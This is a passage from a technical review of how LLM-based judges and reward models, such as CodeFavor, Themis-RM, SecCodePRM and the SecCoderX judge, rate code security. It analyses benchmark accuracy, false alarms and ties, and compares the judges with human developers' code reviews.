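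Wu and colleagues measured each stage on four collections of vulnerable and secure programs. These are the averages:

| Version of the judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 61.9 | 55.7 | 57.7 |
| Trained on labels without reasoning | 62.1 | 49.3 | 53.8 |
| Trained on labels with reasoning | 64.3 | 62.9 | 62.6 |
| After reinforcement learning, no CWE supplied | 54.0 | 78.8 | 64.0 |
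| After reinforcement learning, CWE supplied | 59.4 | 81.2 | 67.9 |

Training Qwen3-8B on labels alone made it perform worse than before training. Adding the teacher's reasoning raised F1 by almost nine points over labels alone. The model normally reasons before it answers, so training it to answer immediately may have suppressed useful reasoning.

The gain from reinforcement learning is harder to interpret, because a judge can raise its F1 by flagging more programs. On a test set in which half the programs are vulnerable, a judge that flagged every program would have a precision of 50, a recall of 100 and an F1 of about 67. Half is a reasonable assumption, since datasets of this kind typically pair each vulnerable program with its repair. On 100 such programs, the averages in the table imply that the judge would catch about 31 of the 50 vulnerable programs before reinforcement learning and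 wrongly flag about 18 of the 50 secure ones. Afterwards, with the CWE supplied, it would catch about 41 and wrongly flag about 28, so the number of correct verdicts would hardly change. Reinforcement learning seems to have made the judge more likely to flag programs without making it much more accurate. That may suit a tool that sends doubtful code to a reviewer, but a judge used as a reward would often penalise secure code.

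Supplying the CWE improves accuracy. By the same calculation, it prevents about six of the false alarms and catches one more vulnerable program. Without the CWE, a judge must work out which weaknesses to check for. A judge told to look for SQL injection can go straight to the query and follow the visitor's input, while one without that hint also has to consider missing permission checks, weak password storage, leaked error messages and many other weaknesses.

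Each additional weakness a judge checks for also adds a chance of a false alarm. Suppose a judge wrongly reports any given weakness in 3% of secure programs, and that its mistakes on different weaknesses are independent. If it checks for one weakness, it wrongly flags 3% of secure programs, but if it checks for 20, it wrongly flags about 46%. Real mistakes are not independent, but checking for more weaknesses still increases false alarms.

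SecCoderX can supply the CWE because Wu and colleagues wrote its training tasks to provoke particular weaknesses, so the CWE number for each task is already known. A developer who wants a judgment on an ordinary program has no such number, and asking about many CWEs in turn would bring back the false alarms.

### Scoring code while it is being written

The judges described so far score only finished programs. In *SecCodePRM*, Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2026) trained a process reward model, which scores each step as it appears. A step is a block of code ending at a blank line. After each block, the judge reads everything up to that point and estimates whether the new block is secure.

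Training such a judge requires a label for every block, but most datasets label only whole programs. Where a dataset contains both a vulnerable program and its repair, Yu and colleagues align the two texts to find the differences. They label any block of the vulnerable program that overlaps a difference as vulnerable, and every other block in both programs as secure. In the user lookup, the block that builds the query by joining strings would be labeled vulnerable, and the block that opens the database connection would be labeled secure.

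Further rules remove blocks that contain only comments and merge a stray `return 0;` into the block before it if both have the same label. Functions that call a vulnerable function are also labeled "vulnerable". When there is no repaired version to compare against, every block gets the label of the whole program, which must mislabel many harmless blocks.

Labels based on the differences between a vulnerable program and its repaired version can be wrong. A repair may also rename variables or rearrange code, in which case the harmless blocks it changes are labeled vulnerable. If the repair only adds a missing permission check as a new block, the vulnerable program may have no changed block to label.

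Yu and colleagues also found that vulnerable programs are much longer than secure ones in two popular datasets. In BigVul, vulnerable programs in the training set average 720 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) and secure ones average 256. In the unpaired part of PrimeVul, the averages are 1,508 and 342. A judge could do well on either by labeling long programs as vulnerable, so Yu and colleagues excluded both from training. Pairs of programs from before and after a repair avoid this problem because the two versions are almost the same length.

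The judge starts from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, with an added output layer that gives each block a probability of being secure and a probability of being vulnerable. Training raises the probability of the correct label. Because vulnerable blocks are rare, mistakes on them count for more. Without that weighting, the model could do well by calling everything secure. The reward for block t is the difference between the two probabilities:

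r_t = P(secure) − P(vulnerable)

It runs from −1 to 1. A sudden fall from one block to the next suggests that the new block introduced a weakness.

To judge a whole program, the block scores have to become one number. A plain average would let many harmless blocks hide a dangerous one, so Yu and colleagues give low scores more weight:

R = Σ w_i · r_i, where w_i = e^(−r_i/τ) / Σ_j e^(−r_j/τ)

The constant τ controls how strongly the lowest scores dominate. Suppose a program has three blocks with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and −0.7. Their plain average is 0.33, which looks fairly safe. With τ set to 1, the third block gets about 70% of the weight and the total becomes −0.24. Giving low scores more weight is sensible because an attacker needs only one way in.

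An experiment on the SVEN benchmark supports the idea. The judge chose among ten candidate programs, and CodeQL determined which were secure. The judge chose a secure program 62% of the time when it used an average that gave more weight to the highest scores, and 85% of the time when it used a rule based on the lowest score or on the final block. The best possible result was 92%.

On finished programs, SecCodePRM's accuracy depends heavily on the dataset. It correctly judged 97% of programs in the paired part of PrimeVul, but only 72% of SVEN programs with one of four weaknesses in memory handling or arithmetic. Yu and colleagues describe a training set corresponding to each test set, so unfamiliarity alone does not explain the gap. The high PrimeVul accuracy may partly reflect regularities in that dataset.

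Block-by-block detection in partial code is much harder. On SVEN, 45% of the blocks the judge flagged were vulnerable, and it found 56% of the vulnerable blocks. On ReposVul, which draws on whole projects, its accuracy was 99.3% but its F1 was only 23.8%. Fewer than one block in 300 in that test set is vulnerable, so a judge that called every block secure would be even more accurate but find no vulnerabilities. The best result was on the PreciseBugs dataset, where F1 is 90 in the results table but 100 in the accompanying text.

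CWEval is a more independent test because its verdicts come from attacks, while SecCodePRM was trained mainly on repairs. For each of the 119 tasks, a coding model wrote 20 candidate programs, and the judge chose one. The table shows how often the chosen program worked, and how often it worked and also resisted the attack. QwenPRM is a process reward model with no special training in security, and the baseline uses only the coding model's own probabilities.

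| Coding model | Selection method | Works | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Model's own probabilities | 56.8% | 32.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | QwenPRM | 57.1% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | SecCodePRM | 59.7% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Model's own probabilities | 67.1% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | QwenPRM | 73.1% | 47.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | SecCodePRM | 78.2% | 54.6% |

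SecCodePRM raised the share of working and secure programs by 10 percentage points for the smaller coding model and 13 for the larger. QwenPRM, which was not trained for security, achieved about half of that gain. The two judges differ by five tasks for the smaller model and eight for the larger, which is encouraging but not a large sample.

Some of the improvement came from choosing programs that worked, but the judge also favoured secure ones. Among the larger model's working programs, the secure share rose from about 62% with the baseline to 70% with SecCodePRM. For the smaller model, it rose from about 57% to 72%. SecCodePRM's advantage faded when five choices were allowed per task. For the smaller model, QwenPRM found a working and secure program on 51.3% of tasks and SecCodePRM on 49.6%.

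Selecting for security did not hurt performance on ordinary programming problems. On LiveCodeBench, which has no security focus, a 32-billion-parameter coding model solved 55.2% of problems when SecCodePRM chose among its solutions and 53.2% with the baseline. However, the judge ranked only finished programs in these experiments. They do not show how well it would steer a coding model by rejecting bad blocks partway through a program, which is the main reason for scoring steps.

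### What each judge needs and what it misses

None of these judges needs to run or compile the code. Their other requirements differ:

| Judge | Input when scoring | Output |
|---|---|---|
| CodeFavor | Task, two programs, criterion | The better program |
| Themis-RM | Task, one program, usually a criterion | A number |
| SecCoderX reward model | One program, suspected CWE | Reasoning and a yes-or-no verdict |
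| SecCodePRM | The code written so far | A score for each block |

A CodeFavor model compares two programs and picks one even if both are vulnerable. Themis-RM can rank any number of programs with little compute, but the one it scores highest may only be the least bad of a vulnerable set. The SecCoderX judge can reject every program, but if it accepts several, its yes-or-no verdicts don't rank them. Each verdict also requires a written analysis that can run to thousands of tokens.

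SecCodePRM scores a block using only the code above it, but some weaknesses depend on what comes later. In C, for example, releasing a piece of memory is dangerous only if a later line uses that memory. A function may also read untrusted input in one block and check it in the next, so an early warning could be premature. Yu and colleagues argue that experts can recognise a flaw after reading 40% to 60% of the code. However, they measured how far into a program the vulnerable code extends, and knowing where a flaw lies is easier than noticing it on a first reading.

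Accounting for the rest of the repository is a problem for every design. CodeFavor was trained on short snippets, and Themis-RM's commit pairs come from single-file changes, so its training favours weaknesses visible in one file. The SecCoderX judge is mostly given isolated functions. SecCodePRM can accept up to 128,000 tokens and was trained partly on code from whole projects, but somebody still has to decide which files to include. On PreciseBugs, where programs often exceed 10,000 tokens, its F1 on finished code was 0.59.

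A security expert reviewing the user lookup would ask questions such as where `name` comes from and who may call the function, but the answers may all be in files that the judge never receives.

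## How often do judges pick the more secure version?

In 2024, most large general-purpose models picked the version labelled secure in 94% to 99.5% of CodePrefBench's security pairs. In 2026, Paul and colleagues tested existing reward models on the security pairs of their own benchmark, Themis-CodeRewardBench. Those models scored 14.5% to 78.3%, while random guessing would score 50%. Only their own Themis-RM models came close to the 2024 results, scoring 93% to 95% in versions with at least 4 billion parameters.

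The two studies used different kinds of judge, code pairs and instructions, so the gap between their results is not evidence that judges got worse in two years. Their detailed results help to separate the effects of these differences.

### Near-perfect scores on analyser-made pairs

Liu and colleagues gave each prompted judge the task, both programs and a criterion that named security. The table shows how ten of their judges did on the 207 pairs. The counts are calculated from the published percentages, and each undecided pair counts as half a point.

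| Prompted judge | Score | Right | Undecided | Wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral Large 2 | 99.5% | 206 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 99.0% | 205 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98.1% | 203 | 0 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.8% | 201 | 3 | 3 |
| Codestral 22B | 94.0% | 189 | 11 | 7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 90.3% | 186 | 2 | 19 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 85.0% | 159 | 34 | 14 |
| Mistral 7B | 78.5% | 143 | 39 | 25 |
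| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 71.3% | 91 | 113 | 3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52.7% | 11 | 196 | 0 |

Security was by far the easiest part of the benchmark for these models. The best prompted judge scored only 68.9% on correctness and 81.2% on efficiency. The security pairs are probably easier because an analyser's rule matches a pattern visible in the source code, whereas a judge picking the correct program has to work out what both programs do with unusual inputs. A model that has read many warnings about SQL injection can recognise a query built by joining strings without following the rest of the program.

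Scores this high leave little room to compare strong judges. Each pair counts for about half a percentage point, so Mistral Large 2's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet is three pairs, and a newer model could beat Mistral by only one pair. Some of the remaining errors may be due to wrong labels, because the repaired programs only had to pass the analysers' checks.

Small models could reach the same range with training. The final CodeFavor judges, which have 7 to 12 billion parameters, scored between 90.3% and 98.6%.

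### When a judge calls both versions insecure

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemma 2 27B did much worse than the other seven of the ten largest prompted judges. Gemma 2 27B scored 80.8%. The smaller Gemma 2 9B scored 52.7% because it almost never chose a version, not because it guessed. Liu and colleagues report that these models called many pairs equally insecure, although they were prompted to give a definite answer.

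The paper is inconsistent about how often judges were undecided. According to the text, judges called up to 47.3% of pairs equally insecure. In the results table, 47.3 is the number in brackets beside Gemma 2 9B's score. According to the caption, the brackets give the range of uncertain responses, half of which count towards the score. The figures make sense only if the number in brackets is half the undecided share. DeepSeek V2.5, for example, has 0.2 in brackets, but a single undecided pair out of 207 would be about 0.5%. Human developers called 73.9% of pairs equally secure, and the number in their brackets is about half that, 37.0. Gemma 2 9B was therefore undecided on almost 95% of the pairs, twice the share given in the text.

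Giving half credit for ties can rank judges misleadingly. Mistral 7B scores higher than Gemini 1.5 Pro, but it chose wrongly on 25 of the 168 pairs it decided, compared with three of 94 for Gemini. Gemini may have decided only the clearer cases, so its error rate might rise if it had to choose every time. Still, it scored 71.3% much more because it declined to choose than because it couldn't recognise the weakness.

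That reluctance can be reasonable. If a repair left a second weakness in place, "both are insecure" is the right assessment, even though it scores only half a point. Liu and colleagues also suggest that a model may be harder to trick into helping with an attack if it declines to compare insecure programs. But such a judge is nearly useless for producing rankings or rewards, because a tie gives no reason to prefer either program.

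CodeFavor training removed the ties, and Gemma 2 9B then scored 92.3% as a classifier and 96.6% when it wrote feedback before its verdict. The untrained model had never picked the wrong version, so the whole gain came from pairs on which it had declined to choose. The model may therefore have learned mainly to give an answer, and the 40-point rise does not show that it learned much about security.

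### Reward models on the same pairs

Themis-CodeRewardBench includes 173 of CodePrefBench's 207 security pairs, which allows a closer comparison. The next table shows the accuracy of selected reward models on those 173 pairs, on the 769 pairs from merged security fixes, and on all 991 security pairs in Themis-CodeRewardBench.

| Reward model | CodePrefBench pairs | Merged fixes | All security pairs |
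|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LMUnit 72B | 23.1% | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| R3-Qwen3-14B | 25.4% | 30.6% | 30.2% |
| AceCodeRM-32B | 52.0% | 47.7% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-Nemotron-32B-GenRM-Principle | 77.5% | 60.5% | 64.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 71.7% | 72.6% | 73.0% |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 60.1% | 75.4% | 73.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 65.9% | 76.2% | 75.0% |
| Athene-RM-70B | 80.9% | 77.4% | 78.3% |
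| Themis-RM-0.6B | 86.7% | 87.6% | 87.7% |
| Themis-RM-4B | 95.4% | 92.5% | 92.9% |
| Themis-RM-8B | 94.8% | 92.7% | 93.3% |
| Themis-RM-14B | 96.5% | 95.2% | 95.4% |
| Themis-RM-32B | 96.0% | 94.0% | 94.6% |

Analyser-made pairs don't seem to be easier than maintainers' fixes for every judge, so a difference in difficulty may not explain the gap between the two studies. Most existing reward models don't do best on the CodePrefBench pairs. Of the eight existing models in the benchmark that have at least 70 billion parameters and output a plain number, seven did worse on the CodePrefBench pairs than on the merged fixes. Nvidia's Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward did 15 points worse.

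Athene-RM-70B, from the company Nexusflow, scored highest of the existing models on these pairs, at 80.9%. The 86.2% published for a much smaller model, CodeScaler-1.7B, looks like a misprint. No whole number of correct answers out of 173 gives that percentage, and the model's overall security score implies about 67.6%.

The 34 pairs that the newer benchmark leaves out cannot explain the large gap either. Mistral Large 2 made one mistake on the full set, so it was right on at least 172 of the 173 shared pairs.

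Several base models appear in both studies, including Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The Allen Institute for AI turned this model into a reward model that scored 71.7% on the 173 pairs. When Liu and colleagues prompted the original model directly, it was wrong or undecided on only six of all 207 pairs, so it was right on at least 96.5% of the 173. The base model could evidently recognise these weaknesses, but the reward model's scores often failed to reflect them.

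The prompted model saw both programs at once, was instructed to assess security, and wrote feedback before its verdict. The reward model scored each program separately and gave no reasons. Separate scoring cannot be the main obstacle, because Themis-RM also scores one program at a time without giving reasons, and it gets about 95% of the same pairs right. The instruction to assess security is a more likely explanation for the difference.

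### What naming the criterion adds

When Liu and colleagues left the criterion empty, their judge based on Mistral Nemo got 26 fewer of the 207 security pairs right than it did with the criterion filled in, and the one based on Mistral 7B got 37 fewer. Both judges still saw the two programs side by side. Without a criterion they scored 82.6% and 73.9%, close to the 70% to 81% that the better existing reward models reached on almost the same pairs.

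Leaving the criterion empty hurt judgments of correctness less than judgments of security. On correctness, the larger judge gained 1.8 points and the smaller one lost 4.5. A judge may assess by default whether code works, so it loses little when nobody asks it to. It has less reason to choose a longer, more careful program over a short one that does the same job.

Part of the loss may come from the unfamiliar input, since these judges had always received a criterion in training. Paul and colleagues tested a smaller change on Themis-RM-8B, replacing the security prompt with one that listed all the criteria. Its accuracy on security pairs fell from 93.3% to 91.4%, a difference of 19 out of 991 pairs. Themis-RM had trained on many security comparisons, some of them with that general prompt, so it depended less on a security-specific prompt.

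A judge can still choose the wrong version when it is given an explicit criterion. Qwen3-Nemotron-32B-GenRM-Principle, which Nvidia designed to judge answers against a written principle, scored 77.5% on the CodePrefBench pairs, which is high for an existing reward model but far below the best prompted judges. Its accuracy was 17 points lower on merged fixes. Large prompted judges might also be less accurate on merged fixes than on analyser-made pairs, so their scores of 94% to 99.5% may not carry over to the rest of the Themis benchmark.

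### Scores below 50%

LMUnit, a 72-billion-parameter model from Contextual AI, chose the secure version in only 14.5% of pairs. Ties are a more plausible explanation than a consistent preference for insecure code, because Paul and colleagues found that scores written as text are coarse. If a judge gives both versions of the user lookup 4 out of 5, a strict scoring rule would count the pair as a failure because the judge has not ranked the parameterised query higher.

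The treatment of ties strongly affects such judges' scores. Under the strict rule, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on CodePrefBench would fall from 71.3% to 44.0%, and Gemma 2 9B's from 52.7% to 5.3%. A score far below 50% is therefore poor evidence that a judge prefers vulnerable code.

Ties explain only part of the gap. If every pair LMUnit missed were a tie, half credit would raise its score to 57%. The same generous assumption would raise R3-Qwen3-14B, which also writes its scores, from 30% to 65%. Both would remain well below Themis-RM. Models that output a decimal number seldom give two different programs exactly the same score, so ties cannot account for Athene-RM-70B's 78.3% or AceCodeRM-32B's 49.5%.

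AceCodeRM-32B specialises in code, but it did no better than chance on security pairs, compared with 73.7% on correctness pairs. Other existing models showed a smaller gap in the same direction. Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, for example, scored 88.8% on correctness and 73.3% on security. In CodePrefBench, by contrast, the prompted judges scored far higher on security than on correctness. Which criterion is harder depends on how subtle the faults in the pairs are and on what the judge has learned or been told to look for.

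### Does Themis-RM benefit from a familiar test?

Themis-RM's lead could be misleading, because the same search terms and selection methods determined which commits counted as security fixes in both its training pairs and the test pairs. The two sets came from different projects and dates, and Paul and colleagues removed any training example whose task shared a run of 13 words or word fragments with a benchmark task. But a model could still learn the typical features of fixes found this way and then do worse on other fixes.

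The 222 security pairs from other sources help test whether familiarity with the search gave Themis-RM-8B a large advantage on the merged fixes. Themis-RM-8B was right on 212 of the 222 pairs (95.5%) and Athene-RM-70B on 181 (81.5%). This 14-point lead is close to the 15-point lead on the merged fixes, which suggests that familiarity did not give Themis-RM-8B a large advantage.

The check is not fully independent of Themis-RM's training data. Most of the 222 pairs come from CodePrefBench, where GPT-4o repaired the vulnerable code. Themis-RM was trained on data that included about 39,000 pairs of vulnerable programs and artificial fixes, most of them from a collection called ProSec. The two sets of repairs may share features that have little to do with security, such as extra checks or a more cautious style. The remaining sources are too small to show whether such features affected the score.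 One contributes eight pairs, on which existing reward models scored anywhere from 0% to 100%.

Security examples in training probably explain most of Themis-RM's lead. The 8-billion-parameter version trained only on correctness pairs reached 75.6% on security, and versions trained only on speed, memory use or readability scored between 67.7% and 69.3%. Good existing reward models of the same size score similarly, such as Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B with 75.0%. General knowledge of code quality seems to be enough for about three-quarters of the pairs. A reward model needs examples of security comparisons to do much better, while a strong general model may need only an instruction to compare the programs for security.

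### Judging one program at a time

In all these tests, one version was more secure by definition, and the judge only had to pick it. When a developer asks whether a single program is vulnerable, the judge has no other version to compare it with. Wu and colleagues tested eight judges on this task with four collections of vulnerable and secure programs. Two of the judges, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, were commercial models from 2025 that answered from a prompt. Every judge received the number of the suspected CWE except R2Vul 7B, which used its own prompt.

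The main measure was F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Interpreting the results requires knowing how many programs in each collection are vulnerable, which can be calculated from the published recalls. PrimeVul's test set has 870 programs, and recalls of 66.44%, 80.69% and 84.37% correspond to 289, 351 and 367 programs out of 435, exactly half the set. By the same calculation, half of the 2,222 programs in SVEN, half of the 6,668 in ProSec and 906 of the 1,838 in R2Vul are vulnerable.

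Always answering "vulnerable" gives an F1 of 66.7 on an evenly balanced set and would average 66.5 across these four collections. The best real judge, the SecCoderX reward model, averaged 67.9. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 66.3 and 65.1, both slightly below the 66.5 from always answering "vulnerable".

F1 hides this problem because it gives no credit for recognising secure code. The false-alarm rate, the share of secure programs that a judge wrongly flags, makes the problem visible. Let V be the number of vulnerable programs and S the number of secure ones. A judge correctly flags recall × V programs. From the definition of precision, it must also flag recall × V × (1/precision − 1) secure programs. Dividing by S gives:

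false-alarm rate = recall × (1/precision − 1) × V/S

On PrimeVul, the SecCoderX judge flagged 81% of the vulnerable programs and about 80% of the secure ones. The second figure is 0.807 × (1/0.503 − 1) × 1, where 0.807 is the judge's recall, 0.503 is its precision, and 1 is the ratio of vulnerable to secure programs. On R2Vul, the judge flagged 71% of the vulnerable programs and, by the same calculation, 26% of the secure ones.

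The table shows the formula's results for five of the eight judges. Each pair of numbers is recall, then the false-alarm rate. The last column is the average share of correct verdicts when vulnerable and secure programs are equally common.

| Judge | Average F1 | PrimeVul | SVEN | ProSec | R2Vul | Correct verdicts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SecCoderX reward model 8B | 67.9 | 81 / 80 | 84 / 61 | 89 / 68 | 71 / 26 | 61% |
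| R2Vul 7B | 66.7 | 75 / 76 | 84 / 79 | 86 / 81 | 85 / 29 | 58% |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.3 | 66 / 55 | 83 / 50 | 87 / 61 | 68 / 41 | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.1 | 84 / 79 | 90 / 81 | 95 / 94 | 84 / 76 | 53% |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.4 | 38 / 31 | 64 / 27 | 76 / 44 | 42 / 16 | 63% |
| Always "vulnerable" | 66.5 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 50% |

Wu and colleagues conclude from the F1 scores that their judge outperforms larger commercial models. By the share of correct verdicts, GPT-4.1 performs about as well as their judge, and Qwen3-14B, a general model with a much lower F1, does slightly better than both. Qwen3-14B misses more vulnerable programs but raises far fewer false alarms. Which model is preferable depends on the use, but the F1 ranking mostly favors models that flag code more readily.

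On SVEN, Gemini 2.5 Flash called nearly every program vulnerable, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small coding model, called nearly every program secure. Gemini had an F1 of 66.2, compared with 31.2 for the small model, but it gave the correct verdict on 54% of the programs and the small model on 57%.

A judge's accuracy also depends on how closely the test programs resemble its training data. R2Vul 7B, which comes from the same project as the R2Vul collection, was right on about 78% of the programs there, but on only 49% to 53% in each of the other three collections. The SecCoderX judge, whose reinforcement learning used R2Vul's training programs, also did best on R2Vul. It had earlier been trained on PrimeVul too, but it was right on only about 50% of PrimeVul's test programs.

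These figures can be put on the same scale as the pairwise results. Suppose someone matches each vulnerable program with a secure one, asks a judge about each separately, and prefers the one it does not flag. If a tie counts as half, then:

preference accuracy = ½ × (1 + recall − false-alarm rate)

This rate equals the share of correct verdicts, so GPT-4.1 would score about 62% and the SecCoderX judge about 61%. On PrimeVul, the SecCoderX judge would flag both programs in at least 60% of the pairs, however the programs were paired. Gemini 1.5 Pro behaved similarly on CodePrefBench, where it called both versions insecure in most pairs.

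The older prompted judges had a much easier task. They could look for the difference between two versions of the same program, and many of the weaknesses matched well-known patterns. PrimeVul's vulnerabilities come from real C and C++ projects, where a flaw may be a single missing length check. A yes-or-no verdict also leaves out how confident the judge is. A judge might be 90% sure that the flawed program is vulnerable and 60% sure that the safe one is. It would rank the two correctly but flag both as vulnerable.

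False alarms are an even bigger problem in ordinary code, where vulnerable programs are rarer than in these test sets. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 programs have the suspected weakness. At its R2Vul error rates, the SecCoderX judge would catch about 35 of them and wrongly flag about 247 secure programs, so only one warning in eight would be correct. At its PrimeVul error rates, it would catch about 40 and wrongly flag about 758, so one warning in 20 would be correct, which is no better than picking programs at random.

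## Do developers prefer the more secure version?

Liu and colleagues gave developers the same 207 security pairs that they gave the judges. On almost three-quarters of the pairs, the developers saw no difference in security. When they chose a version, they chose the one labelled secure about 87% of the time. This suggests that the developers mostly overlooked the weaknesses and seldom preferred insecure code. Studies of how people review, accept and request code largely fit that explanation, although some developers knowingly accept a weaker setting or ask for one.

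### How 18 developers voted

Three of the 18 developers voted on each pair, and the majority verdict counted as the human answer. Two-thirds of the group had a degree in computer science, and 95% had programmed for more than two years. In Python, 43% rated themselves advanced and the rest intermediate. Liu and colleagues describe the developers as generalists, so the results provide little evidence about security specialists.

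Across all the pairs, developers took 7.8 minutes per vote on average, and the slowest 1% of votes took 26 minutes or more. Three votes therefore took about 23 minutes of working time, which explains the cost of $6.10 per pair. At nine minutes a vote, the security pairs alone would have taken about 93 hours.

The developers were also confident in their answers, and none reported low confidence on correctness, efficiency or security. On security, they rated their confidence "high" for 80.8% of their answers and "very high" for the other 19.2%, compared with 31.8% "very high" on correctness. Their notes partly explain the difference. They could test by hand whether a program worked, but needed specialist knowledge to judge its security or speed.

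The table shows the majority verdicts. The counts are calculated from the published percentages, so the correctness and efficiency counts may be off by about one pair.

| Quality compared | Right | Undecided | Wrong | Score | Right when decided |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Correctness (660 pairs) | 498 | 124 | 38 | 84.9% | 93% |
| Efficiency (352 pairs) | 245 | 37 | 70 | 74.9% | 78% |
| Security (207 pairs) | 47 | 153 | 7 | 59.7% | 87% |

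A security score of 59.7% looks only slightly better than guessing, but most of it comes from the half points for ties:

59.7% = 22.7% correct choices + ½ × 73.9% ties

right when decided = 22.7 / (100 − 73.9) = 87%

The developers scored higher on efficiency than on security, but their decisions on efficiency were less reliable. They picked one program as faster in about 90% of the efficiency pairs and were wrong in more than a fifth of those. On security, they chose a version in only 54 pairs and were wrong in seven, including the pair in which all three voters preferred `os.popen`.

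The 87% is uncertain because the developers picked a version in so few pairs, and the data are consistent with a range of about 76% to 94%. The pairs they decided were also probably the easier ones, so they might have done worse if they had to choose every time.

Majority voting hides some of what individuals noticed. If each developer independently chose a side on a third of the pairs, at least two of the three would choose a side on only 26%, about the share that the majority decided.

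### Why a tie is not a vote for insecure code

A developer who called two versions equally secure may have missed the difference, found a weakness in both, or decided that the flagged pattern was harmless in that program. The last two judgements would sometimes be reasonable, because the labels came from an analyser. But the best prompted judges picked the version labelled secure in nearly every pair, so there was usually a visible difference, and developers most likely missed it in most of the ties.

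The developers made seven wrong choices, and they should have made many more if they had preferred insecure code. Because they were labelling these pairs for security, convenience or familiarity should have mattered less than if they had been choosing code for their own projects. The study therefore mainly measured whether developers could recognise the safer version. It does not show how much speed or convenience they would give up for it. It is also a single study of 18 generalists reading Python, and specialists or C programmers might notice different weaknesses.

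### Which program would you use?

The general-preference part of CodePrefBench comes closer to measuring what developers want. For each task, Liu and colleagues had DeepSeek V2, a general language model, write eight solutions and selected the two whose text differed most. The developers chose the solution they would use, or skipped the pair if neither was better. The final set has 145 pairs.

If developers valued security and could recognise it, a judge that became better at judging security might also agree with them more often. CodeFavor training provides a rough test of this. The next table shows how many percentage points each judge gained or lost from its score before training.

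| Starting model | CodeFavor version | Security pairs | General-preference pairs |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Mistral Nemo 12B | Classification | +13.7 | −2.1 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | Generation | +13.7 | +0.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Classification | +39.6 | +3.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Generation | +43.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | Classification | +4.9 | +4.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | Generation | +8.3 | +10.4 |
| Mistral 7B | Classification | +17.2 | +2.4 |
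| Mistral 7B | Generation | +11.8 | +8.6 |

Every judge improved on security, but the change in agreement with developers ranged from a loss of three pairs to a gain of 15. Most of these changes are small enough to be due to chance. The judge with the largest security gain agreed with developers no more than before, while the judge with the largest gain in agreement had improved on security by only 8.3 points. Training also made the judges better at recognising correct code, which could explain the gains in agreement even if security played no part.

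The larger prompted judges show no clear connection either. Claude 3.5 Sonnet far outscored Gemini 1.5 Pro on the security pairs but agreed with the developers on slightly fewer of the general pairs, 64.8% against 66.6%.

These results can't show whether developers value security, because Liu and colleagues did not choose the general pairs to differ in security. No label records which version is safer, and in many pairs both versions may be safe or share the same flaw. A judge that learned to spot every SQL injection would score no higher on this set if no pair contained one. Where the versions do differ in security, the developers may not have noticed.

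In a better test, researchers would show developers the security pairs and ask which version they would use, without mentioning security. The researchers would then explain the weakness and ask again. Developers who changed their minds had probably overlooked the weakness, and those who still chose the vulnerable version would have to explain why.

### Looking for a weakness and recognising it

Experiments on code review do something similar with one program at a time. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 participants, most of them software developers, to review a change to a Java program that manages employees' holidays. The instructions did not mention security. Some participants saw a query that joined an employee's number to a SQL command, much like version B of the user lookup. The others saw code that never checked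 a number, so a user could gain an unfair advantage by entering a negative one. Both versions also contained an ordinary bug, which helped the researchers tell whether people who missed the vulnerability had made a serious effort.

In the first review, 45% of the participants found the vulnerability. The researchers then told everyone that the code contained one, without saying what kind, and let them look again. Another 14% found it, and 41% never did. The warning helped only about a quarter of those who had missed the vulnerability at first, and the rest apparently needed more than a warning to find it.

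Participants were seven times as likely to detect the SQL injection as the unchecked number. Textbooks describe SQL injection, and a query built by joining strings is a familiar warning sign. A reviewer can see the danger in a negative number only by imagining what a dishonest user might do with it.

*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested how much instructions help reviewers find vulnerabilities. The 150 participants reviewed a code change with two vulnerabilities: an error message that revealed sensitive information and a cryptographic algorithm no longer considered safe. One group received ordinary review instructions. Another learned that the researchers were interested in security and read a definition of a vulnerability. Two more groups received the same security instructions and a checklist. One group's checklist was general and based on guidance from OWASP, a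 software security foundation, while the other's was short and written for this code change.

Asking for a security review made detection eight times as likely. The checklists did not significantly improve detection further, even though the short one was tailored to the vulnerabilities in the code. The multiples in both studies are probably ratios of odds, not probabilities, as is common in this kind of analysis. If so, a reviewer with a 10% chance of finding a flaw would have about a 47% chance when asked for a security review, not 80%.

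The instruction is much like a judge's criterion prompt, but people also need to know what a weakness looks like. The CodePrefBench developers compared programs for security and still called most pairs equally secure, and 60 of the participants in the 2021 experiment never found a vulnerability they knew was there.

Instructions also affect the code people write. Braz and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 40 computer science students wrote code to store passwords. Half received instructions that did not mention security, and none of them stored the passwords securely. Of the 20 whose instructions asked for a secure solution, 12 achieved some level of security.

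Developers who work with AI assistants often overlook security weaknesses too. In the 14 coding sessions described in *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), only two participants caught a security problem that the task had not mentioned. One noticed that the assistant's code took a user's identity from the submitted request, so anyone could edit another person's profile. The other asked the assistant whether there were further security concerns and learned that an attacker could flood the site with traffic. The other 12 either did not review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities.

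### Votes on what a program shows

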